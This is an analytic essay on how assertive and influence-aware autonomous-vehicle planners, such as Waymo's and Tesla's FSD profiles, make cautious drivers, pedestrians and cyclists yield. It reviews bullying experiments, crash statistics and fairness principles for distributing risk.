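People also learn when a car is timid. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the encounter between pedestrian and car as a game of chicken, in which two players head for a collision and the one who gives way loses. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they would be hurt far worse in a crash and the driver may be drunk or inattentive. If the car is automated and averse to risk, that reason largely disappears. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball writes that pedestrians will be able to cross "with impunity" if the car can detect them and has room to brake.

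The yielding threshold, L/(G + L), applies to the pedestrian as well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing now rather than waiting is worth 1 to her and being hit is a loss of 100,000. The threshold is then about 0.99999, so she should wait if human drivers stop 99.9% of the time but go if an automated car stops 99.9999% of the time. She needs to be nearly certain that a car will stop before she can safely exploit its caution, so a car that only usually stops would still deter her.

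Millard-Ball thinks this may encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, though according to UC Santa Cruz's account of his model, the cars' weak bargaining position would also slow them in cities and could hold back their adoption. A pedestrian who steps out at a marked crossing in front of a car that is sure to stop is often just using the priority the law already gives her, so it would be wrong to call all of this bullying.

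*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studied a case in which the person did not have priority. In its online game, a participant's car and an automated car started at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds taken. A participant "bullied" the automated car by forcing it to back off the bridge when it had priority, or by blocking it until the round ended.

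For the 18 people in the control group, the car always backed off to avoid a collision. For the other 37, it retaliated in the next round if they bullied it. It drove onto the bridge and crawled across, sounding its horn, until the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

About 15% of people in each group never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 who faced retaliation (p = 0.0016). One control participant said that the other car was "completely submissive", so they did whatever helped them win. In the control group, 91% of people called the car's driving fair, but only 32% said the same of their own. In the retaliation group, 73% called their own driving fair.

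This is good evidence that a small reward is enough to make many people push a timid car aside, but weaker evidence that retaliation deters them. Cooper and colleagues did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. The car also met the same person again within moments, so it could punish whoever had pushed it aside. In a city, the next person to meet the car would usually be someone else, and a car crawling across a bridge would delay everyone behind it.

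Cooper and colleagues' calculations also show that the car's best strategy in this game is always to take the bridge first, wherever it starts, if there is no limit on how far it may lower the participant's earnings and it need not respect priority. To make a car that resists bullying without bullying people itself, they had to add the rule that it cooperates until provoked. An influence-aware planner that maximises only its own reward has no such rule.

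### When somebody could be hurt

Sagheb's drivers lost 100 points for a collision, and the cautious car on Cooper's bridge always backed away. Simulators can show that people learn a car's habits and act on them, but not how bold people would be if they could get hurt. The lack of danger probably makes people more willing to pass, so a pushy car could keep its influence for longer on a real road. Participants also know to watch for an encounter. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about drivers who fail to yield because they never saw the car, or about how often induced braking would injure someone.

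They also compress the learning, since few drivers will meet one automated car 36 times in an afternoon. But the cars in a fleet run the same software, so what a driver learns from one applies to the next, as long as she can recognise it. Recognition seems to matter. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews a field experiment in which drivers followed automated and human-driven cars, and responded differently to the automated ones only when they could identify them by sight.

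Other road evidence also suggests that people take advantage of automated cars, although less clearly than the bridge game does. In a field experiment reviewed in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated vehicle, and attributed this to people exploiting its defensive driving. The same review cites recorded traffic in which drivers kept shorter time gaps behind Waymo's automated cars than behind human-driven ones. Drivers may also follow closely simply because they trust a car that moves smoothly. Accepting a smaller gap in front of the car is better evidence of exploitation, because the driver is relying on the car to make room.

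Much of the evidence on pedestrians still comes from questionnaires and virtual reality. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations, and thought doing so was less dangerous. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026) compared virtual crossings in traffic that was either all automated or all human-driven. In the Newcastle sessions, high-urgency crossings, which leave less margin for error, were more common when the vehicles were automated. The VR study measured behaviour rather than intention, but its participants, like the survey respondents, faced no risk of being hit.

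On city streets, some people have stopped self-driving cars for worse reasons than to save a few seconds. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that in January 2026 a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo robotaxi by crossing in front of it, then punched its windows and threatened to kill the three passengers. The car stayed put while he stood close by, and Waymo's support staff told the passengers that they would not direct it away. It left after about six minutes, when bystanders distracted him and he moved far enough away. Griffith notes that a taxi driver would have driven off. Waymo called the incident a "rare occurrence", and a handful of reports can't show how common such attacks are.

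Passengers don't always blame the car's caution. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a rider in Los Angeles whose car was surrounded by five people on e-bikes. He felt safer than he would have with a human driver, partly because the cameras were recording and partly because a driver might have panicked.

Carscoops' *PSA* describes a September 2026 video in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab stops, and he tries again. A Jeep stuck behind it has to change lanes to get past, so the prank also puts an uninvolved driver at risk.

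## How assertive are the automated cars now on the road?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with no human driver in several American cities. These cars used to be easy to push in front of. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that they would wait for anyone who reached a stop sign at the same moment. In an NPR interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, she explained that the more assertive driver usually goes first in that situation, but a Waymo would always let the other driver go.

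By late 2025 Waymo had deliberately made its cars more assertive. Tesla's software drives under the owner's supervision and lets the owner choose among several driving styles. Tesla calls the fastest one "Mad Max".

### What Waymo has said

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", because the city gets so busy. He also said cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

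This is good evidence that Waymo intended the change, but not of how much space the cars now claim from other people. Ludwick's reasons are partly commercial, since a robotaxi that waits less can carry more passengers. They also plausibly reflect real traffic problems. One regular passenger told Bindley that her Waymo once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown but now takes them there happily. Bindley's article has no figures from Waymo on how much delay the new style saves, or how much it causes for others.

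Waymo denies it wants its cars to bend the law. Ludwick said the company designs them to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules sometimes conflict. For example, a driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck should not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either. Most people would cross the line to get around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

When an automated car pulls into the oncoming lane, it imposes on other drivers only if one is close enough to have to slow down. This happened in simulation when Sun and colleagues' selfish car went round an obstacle and the oncoming human driver had to brake.

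### What people have seen

Bystanders' accounts are harder to interpret. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. He was startled and concluded that Waymo had made the software more aggressive. But he was already out of the car's path, so it did not make him stop or move aside. Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos in a tunnel when they changed lanes at the same time, which reminded her of New York taxi drivers. She did not describe anyone having to brake.

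Bindley's account of a four-way stop in San Francisco's Pacific Heights neighbourhood comes closer to induced yielding. A Waymo set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. If a driver on the cross street was due to go next, the Waymo took that driver's turn, but Bindley does not mention one.

The clearest example comes from a June 2026 column in the Los Angeles Times. The columnist was riding in a Waymo at rush hour when it nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to make a left turn, drawing "nasty looks" from human drivers. A car can't enter a full queue unless somebody lets it in, so the Waymo probably induced another driver to yield. Traffic was moving slowly enough that nobody was likely to get hurt, and a human driver might have waited a long time for someone to let them in.

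Other incidents have little to do with influence, since nobody in these accounts gave way because the car made them. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn, and another Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. One resident had heard from a friend that a Waymo rolled through a stop sign, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Such rule-breaking may show poor judgement or faulty software.

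Some of the new assertiveness is the car using the right of way it already had. Bindley told NPR that a Waymo that reaches a stop first is now more likely to go first. The other driver may miss the old courtesy, but she has not lost her turn. She would lose it if the car arrived second but went first because it expected her to wait. Either change would make the fleet look less polite, and anecdotes rarely include enough detail to tell which one occurred.

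### From "Assertive" to "Mad Max"

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over. In January 2022 a test version offered three profiles: Chill, Average and Assertive. According to Tesla's on-screen description, quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs*, a car in Assertive would follow other cars more closely, change lanes more often to gain speed and stay in passing lanes, and it might roll through stop signs. InsideEVs found the differences between the profiles hard to notice in normal driving.

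The rolling stops led to a recall. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes how the feature worked. A car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it met seven conditions. These included that the owner had enabled the feature in the profile settings, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car had a clear view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

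Tesla met NHTSA twice that January, then agreed to disable the feature in up to 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

Tesla's recall is weak evidence that automated cars take advantage of cautious people. If the sensors worked, the car rolled through stop signs only when nobody was there to yield. The risk was that the sensors might miss someone. Tesla reported the rolling stops as the defect, not the parts of the Assertive profile that put more pressure on other drivers, such as following them more closely.

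Tesla used the name "Mad Max" for an early Autopilot profile in 2018, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny as US regulators probe aggressive driving*. It revived the name in October 2025 with FSD version 14.1.2, SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* reports. Tesla's release notes for November 2025, which Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025) reproduces, describe Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, the next-fastest profile. They add that more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds.

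Within days, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the mode. Social media reports of cars exceeding speed limits prompted the request, according to Reuters' *US Agency Asks Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). NHTSA added that the human driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to EVMagz.

The Model Y owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five profiles:

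| Profile | What Tesla tells the owner to expect |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives at or below the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often still |

These descriptions cover speed and lane changes, but not how small a gap the car will enter or how hard it will let another driver brake. A car that changes lanes more often has more chances to make people slow down, but it might change lanes only when there is ample room, so you can't tell from a profile's name whether the car slows other drivers.

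The profiles also change over time. *Tesla tames down Mad Max mode in FSD v14.3 (videos)*, from the Tesla enthusiast site Tesla Oracle, reports that testers found Mad Max calmer after an April 2026 update, although Tesla's notes did not mention a change. In August 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that some owners found Standard too fast, while others had seen Mad Max drive below the speed limit.

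Much of the criticism of FSD concerns speeding. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes a police video of a Tesla travelling at 64 miles per hour in a 45 zone in Parker, Colorado, and a journalist whose car reached 78 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone on the Standard profile. Carscoops reported in October 2026 that a Belgian test also found the software speeding and trying to pass cyclists illegally. Speeding makes a crash worse and leaves others less time to react, but it can happen on an empty road, so it need not involve pressuring anyone. The illegal passes could involve crowding a cyclist until he moves over, but they could also be bad judgement about a road rule.

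### A fleet's setting and an owner's choice

When Waymo makes its software more assertive, the change applies to the whole fleet. The company gains if trips get shorter, but it also has to deal with the complaints, crashes and regulators that follow. Even if the planner gives no weight to other drivers' annoyance, the company has some reason to care about it, since its cars will meet many of the same people again.

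A Tesla owner who selects the Mad Max driving profile gets to his destination sooner. He has much less reason to consider the people his car merges ahead of, because he will probably never meet them again and they can't easily tell which profile he chose. He is partly choosing how much other people should slow down, even though the setting looks like a personal preference, like cabin temperature.

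A faster profile could work by raising G, the car's gain from going first. In the earlier example, tripling G from 4 to 12 lowered the yielding threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. If a driver yields 80% of the time, going ahead of her has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 36 = −4 when G is 4, so the car waits. When G is 12, the value is 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 36 = +2.4, so the car goes, even though she is no more willing to yield and cannot choose the setting.

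Tesla has not said that its profiles adjust any number like G. They might only raise the target speed, which could still lead the car to pass more people because it would catch up with slower traffic more often.

Defenders of selectable profiles can reply that drivers have always chosen how pushy to be. An impatient person who drives himself is limited only by his nerve, while the software can block manoeuvres he would attempt. Other people may be better off if Tesla's Mad Max profile replaces his own driving, but may be worse off if it replaces the Standard profile. Tesla's manual and release notes contain no figures on who selects Mad Max or how those people would otherwise drive.

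Owners also lack full control over the driving style they select. Earlier versions of FSD let them set a maximum speed, but version 14 replaced this setting with the profiles, which control speed and driving style together. An owner who wants to drive slightly faster may therefore have to accept more lane changes. IT之家 reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has no plan to restore the old setting and called it an "anti-pattern", a programmers' term for a poor design. Tesla instead wants FSD to learn the preferences of the people in the car, which would not by itself make it accommodate other road users.

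### Which planners do these cars use?

No public evidence establishes that any deployed planner explicitly optimises over induced yielding. We know from Ludwick's statement that Waymo wanted more assertive cars, but not how the engineers produced them.

Engineers could make a car assertive without an influence-aware planner. They could shorten the gap it needs before it pulls out, have it go as soon as its turn comes, or train it to imitate human drivers, who push in themselves. To a bystander, the resulting car might look just like one that predicts which drivers will brake and merges ahead of them.

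Tesla's manual gives only a general description of the software, in which neural networks use camera images to model the surroundings and decide how to drive. It does not specify whether the car compares how people would respond to different plans. Even without a component that engineers could identify as predicting those responses, a network that learns from human driving could learn to move first where people usually give way.

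A better test would compare how the same car behaves towards different drivers. If, at the same speed and gap size, it waited for aggressive drivers but merged ahead of careful ones, it would be selecting people for their caution. The anecdotes about Waymo and the descriptions of Tesla's profiles do not allow that comparison.

### Other robotaxis, and robotaxis meeting each other

A car can also force people to brake without influencing them in the sense used here. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a malfunction that left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. It also reports that contractors at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had seen the company's software shut down and stop cars dangerously. A driver behind such a car has to brake hard, but the car gains nothing from her braking, and giving other people's comfort more weight in the planner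 would not prevent a software failure.

In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab blocking one another in a standoff. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) mentions earlier standoffs between two cars. He suggests that companies trained their cars to handle erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis behave in unfamiliar ways.

That explanation is plausible, but a video can't confirm it. Two cautious cars could get stuck because each is too unsure that the other will yield, but two assertive cars could get stuck too. If each expects the other to yield, both may start forward, brake when they see the other coming, and try again. A human driver can end this by waving or by losing patience. The standoff shows that robotaxis don't always settle who goes first, so there is reason to doubt that making them all more assertive would keep traffic moving.

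### The crash record

If assertive driving were causing many collisions, we would expect some sign of it in the crash record. Waymo is the best case because it publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver. Other companies do not, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often those companies' cars crash.

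Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its cars' crashes regardless of fault and compares them with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most and for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 95% less frequent.

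Waymo (2026) concludes that at least 841 people avoided an injury. It estimates how many crashes did not happen and counts at least one injured person for each. The estimate depends on the human benchmark, but the gap between that benchmark and Waymo's crash rate is too large for modest errors in the benchmark to erase.

The types of crashes are better evidence of how assertive the cars are than the total number of crashes. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

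| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

If a car often went when it was someone else's turn or forced its way into lanes, and often misjudged whether others would yield, it should have more crashes at intersections and with vehicles alongside. Waymo's cars have far fewer of both, which is strong evidence that they don't routinely push into situations that end in injury.

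The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars are probably the ones hit in most of them. IIHS researchers found a similar pattern in an earlier period. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

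An automated car may be hit from behind through no fault of its own, because it can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has less control over an inattentive driver behind. But some of these crashes could follow a merge that left the driver behind too little room, or an unexpected stop. The published crash categories don't distinguish between these cases.

### Did crashes increase when the style changed?

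Waymo's main results combine all its software versions, so they can't directly show how greater assertiveness affected crashes. The company argues that splitting the miles into short periods would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. But recent miles make up most of the total, so a large increase in crashes would probably show in the combined results.

An earlier total in Waymo's explanation of statistical confidence allows a rough estimate of how its crash rate has changed. Its cars had then driven 71.1 million miles and had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. Over the next 200.2 million miles, they had about 45 more, or 0.22 per million miles, which brought the total to about 79 by June 2026. The human benchmark barely changed between the two totals, from 1.65 to 1.61 crashes per million miles.

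The rate of these crashes roughly halved as the fleet grew. But Waymo also expanded into new cities and improved its software in other ways, and it has not published the date its cars became more assertive, so the comparison can't show that assertive driving made them safer. The decline does make it unlikely that the new style caused a surge in serious collisions.

The IIHS study is more independent but less useful for assessing the recent change, because its data run from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Of that 22%, 64 crashes involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, although some press reports put the difference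 at 65%.

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, the city Ludwick gave as the reason for assertive driving, and 76% lower in Phoenix. Waymo's own analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The figures do not directly conflict, since IIHS included crashes without injuries and covered earlier years, and Waymo adjusted its benchmark for the busier parts of the city. They show how much the size of the advantage depends on which crashes are counted and what they are compared with.

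Neither analysis covers freeways, where the merge in our running example would take place. Human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also notes that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

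### Braking that nobody counts

Waymo's comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a wall. The company excludes these because police databases don't count untouched human-driven vehicles either, and counting them only for Waymo would make its record look worse than it is. But the comparison therefore misses crashes that a pushy car could cause without being touched, whether it is a Waymo or driven by a human.

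When a car makes someone yield, there is usually no crash. Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi made someone brake once every ten miles. That would be about 27 million episodes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, without adding a crash to the table above. The cars could be much safer than human drivers and still go first by making people slow down.

Waymo's public data downloads include mileage and crashes, but not how often other drivers brake for its cars. A fair judgement of the cars' assertiveness would also need the same figure for human drivers, who make others brake when they squeeze into a queue.

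## Who carries the risk when others are made to yield?

Making another driver brake is dangerous on the rare occasions when she brakes too late. A car that relies on her to make space depends partly on her attention and brakes to avoid a crash, without her agreement, while a car that waits for an empty space depends mostly on its own sensors and brakes.

### How the risk moves

Suppose she is driving at 30 metres per second, about 108 kilometres per hour, and the car moves in 20 metres ahead of her at 25 metres per second. She has to slow by 5 metres per second before the gap closes. The later she starts, the harder she must brake.

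| Delay before she brakes | Gap left when she starts | Braking she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 12.5 m | 1 m/s² |
| 3 s | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 4 s | None | She hits the car |

If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, she only has to slow gently. If she reacts two seconds later, perhaps because she was looking over her shoulder, she has to brake harder than 4 m/s², which Arbabi and colleagues' planner counts as hard braking. On packed snow that allows only 2 m/s², a delay of 3 seconds is too long. The planner chose the gap and the speed difference, but it doesn't control her reaction time, her tyres or the road surface. The car can help by speeding up if the lane ahead of it is clear.

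A late reaction also endangers whoever is behind her. Imagine a van following much too closely, 8 metres back, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 3 m/s². If she slows at 1 m/s², the van comes less than 2 metres closer before its driver matches her speed. If she has to brake at 5 m/s², he needs a gap of just over 9 metres to avoid her, so he hits her, perhaps without ever having seen the automated car.

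Yielding carries a risk of being hit from behind, even for a driver that is never distracted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in six of those 48 the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. A car that gets someone else to yield passes this risk to them.

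Waiting can endanger other people too. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, one took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The Waymo had stopped because it wasn't qualified to drive on freeways, so a more assertive planner would not have helped. But drivers can also crash while trying to get around a car that waits too long for a gap, and a fair comparison has to include those crashes.

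When people and automated cars drive differently, one of them has to adapt. In *Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers* (2018), the philosophers Nyholm and Smids question whether the automated cars should always be the ones to do so, since copying people would mean copying some of their bad habits. Human drivers could instead accept technology that makes their own driving safer. An obvious candidate is automatic emergency braking, which Waymo estimates prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. If the cautious driver's car had it, fewer merges ahead of her would end in a crash. But she would have paid for the equipment, and a planner that learned how reliably such cars brake would merge ahead of them more often, which would offset part of the safety gain.

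### Who has the most to lose

A failed prediction does much more harm to a cyclist than to the people in the car. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), estimates harm from each party's sudden change in speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × v,

where m is mass and v is the speed at which the two come together. Take a car of 2,000 kilograms and a cyclist who weighs 90 with the bicycle, meeting at 10 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.6 metres per second and the car's by about 0.4. The planner converts this into a probability of serious injury, using separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people without that protection.

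Vulnerability also gives people a reason to yield, as Millard-Ball observed of pedestrians. A planner that learns from traffic will therefore predict that the people who would be hurt worst in a collision will often yield, and it will take advantage of this unless its objective accounts for their injuries.

Some cautious drivers are also less able to cope with a sudden merge. An older driver may leave long gaps and brake early because she knows she reacts more slowly than she used to. A planner would predict from those habits that she is likely to yield. The same habits may also be a sign that she will handle a tight merge badly, and older people are generally more easily injured. This worry is plausible, but the crash record can't confirm it because Waymo doesn't break its results down by age or by how readily people yield.

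Children are different because nobody should count on them to yield. A Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries and leading to the federal investigation that Teoh and colleagues mention. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), by an expert group advising the European Commission, suggests that automated cars slow down and leave more room around young children, whose movements are hard to predict. A good influence-aware planner should do this anyway, since a child is unlikely to yield.

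More broadly, the group recommends that cars adapt to vulnerable people instead of requiring those people to adapt to the dangers of the road. The group would let a car give cyclists extra space even if this disadvantages drivers, as long as the total harm to drivers didn't rise. A planner that goes first because a cyclist will probably brake makes the cyclist adapt to the car.

Automated cars often have nobody inside to share the risk. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in their comparison were empty when they crashed, so only people outside them could have been hurt. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), risk-based planners usually trade progress against potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. By that measure, an empty car could push in front of a cyclist at almost no risk. The paper proposes a planner that can minimise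 risk from any road user's point of view.

### Fewer crashes, but more for cautious drivers

In an invented example, an automated car has a million encounters, half with cautious drivers and half with bold ones. A passive version of the car crashes 10 times. An influence-aware version crashes 7 times, because it predicts people better and holds up traffic less. But it goes first mainly when the other driver is cautious.

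| Crashes with | Passive car | Influence-aware car | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers | 5 | 6 | +20% |
| Bold drivers | 5 | 1 | −80% |
| Everyone | 10 | 7 | −30% |

Each group has 500,000 encounters, so a cautious driver's risk rises from 10 to 12 crashes per million encounters, while a bold driver's falls from 10 to 2.

If only total harm matters and all crashes are equally bad, the influence-aware car is better. If a crash with a cautious driver did w times as much harm as one with a bold driver, the totals would be 5w + 5 for the passive car and 6w + 1 for the influence-aware car, so the passive car would be better once w exceeded 4. A difference that large is unlikely among people in similar cars, but it is easier to imagine if the cautious group consists of cyclists.

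In its 2017 report, Germany's federal ethics commission on automated driving made a reduction in harm compared with human driving a condition for licensing these cars, but it also put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian calculation. It added that in unavoidable crashes, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in those risks. The van driver in the earlier example is close to being such a person, although adding a small risk is much less serious than sacrificing someone.

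Giving priority to the worst off favours the passive car, whose worst-off group faces 10 crashes per million encounters, compared with 12 for the influence-aware car. Requiring equal risk also favours the passive car, but that principle can favour a car that is more dangerous for everyone. Suppose an improved car had 3 crashes per million encounters with cautious drivers and 1 with bold ones. Everyone would be safer than with the passive car, so it would be perverse to prefer the passive car because its risks are more equal.

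Comparing who bears the risk with who benefits counts more heavily against the influence-aware car. Its passengers save time, while cautious drivers lose some and have six of the seven crashes. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that we may expose someone to risk if this is part of a fair social practice that also works to her advantage. Ordinary traffic can pass this test, because most people who put others at risk by driving also benefit from other people's driving. A cautious driver could share in the benefits of influence-aware cars if she sometimes rode in one, or if they kept traffic moving on her way to work. If she only brakes for them, she seems to get nothing in return.

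Who is responsible for the danger depends on how the crash began. If a driver who isn't looking runs into a self-driving car that is waiting sensibly, she created most of the danger. If the car moved into her path first and she had to brake to avoid it, the car's maker created most of the danger, even if she could have reacted faster.

None of these principles settles every case, but the complaint on behalf of the worst off is the hardest to dismiss, because meeting it might take only a small change. Suppose the influence-aware car gave up its riskiest merges ahead of cautious drivers, and those drivers' crashes fell from 6 to 4. Total crashes would drop to 5, and neither group would be worse off than with the passive car. Raising the car's yielding threshold might be enough to do this.

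### Putting fairness into a planner

Geisslinger and colleagues built several of these principles into their planner. For each trajectory the car could follow, the planner gives every road user a risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. It then calculates a cost for the way the trajectory distributes risk:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

J_B is the average risk, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. J_M depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger they face, but never to zero. The weights w determine how much each principle counts. The planner adds J to penalties for slow progress and discomfort, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. It also has a maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only if it has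 no other option.

The first two terms can be applied to the invented example if each group counts as one road user and risk is measured in crashes per million encounters. The passive car has an average risk of 10 and a difference of 0, so its total is 10w_B, where w_B is the weight on average risk. The influence-aware car has an average of 7 and a difference of 10, so its total is 7w_B + 10w_E, where w_E is the weight on equality. A lower total is better, so the influence-aware car is preferred only if w_E is less than 0.3 times w_B. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests, which would favour the passive car by 10 to 17. They leave the final choice of weights to public agreement.

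A planner of this kind would not make that comparison, because it scores one scene at a time. On the motorway, it would compare the risk to the driver in the next lane with the risk to its own passengers. Each merge could look acceptable and fall well below the maximum risk, yet most of the crashes over a million encounters could involve cautious drivers. To prevent this, the company would have to track who bears the risk across the whole fleet.

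The responsibility term could make matters worse. Under one of its tests, the other driver isn't responsible for a collision that could happen while she is obeying the rules. But Geisslinger and colleagues also treat a driver who hits a car from behind as responsible, as insurers generally do. When an automated car cuts in and she can't stop in time, she is responsible under the second test but not the first. If the second prevailed, the planner would discount her risk because of a danger that its own manoeuvre created.

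They compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the automated car's risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks to each group, those to other road users were significantly lower with the fairer planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, while those to the car were similar. The difference in harm from simulated crashes was less clear, partly because there were few crashes. The other road users did not react to the car, so they could not yield to it. The researchers also left the responsibility term out of the test. The planner can evidently shift risk away from vulnerable people, but its behaviour around people who respond to it remains untested.

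### Compared with human drivers

A defender of influence-aware driving can object that the passive car is the wrong comparison. Most of these encounters would otherwise be with human drivers, who also push in and are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 crashes in the same million encounters, 10 with each group. A cautious driver's risk would then be 20 per million with human drivers and 12 per million with the influence-aware car. That is 40% lower, though her risk would be lower still with the passive car.

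Bonnefon and colleagues use a similar baseline. They recommend that no category of road user face more risk from automated cars than from conventional driving, and they don't accept less congestion as compensation for more injuries. The rule applies separately to every new model and software update, so a good average across a company's cars isn't enough. The influence-aware car in the example would pass, and so would an update that raised cautious drivers' risk by 20% but kept it below the level of conventional driving. Their categories are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in vehicles, so an increase confined to cautious drivers could go unnoticed in the figures for the last group.

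The comparison with human drivers strongly supports allowing the car on the road, but it supports this particular design less strongly if the company could have given cautious drivers most of the same benefit without making them brake so often.

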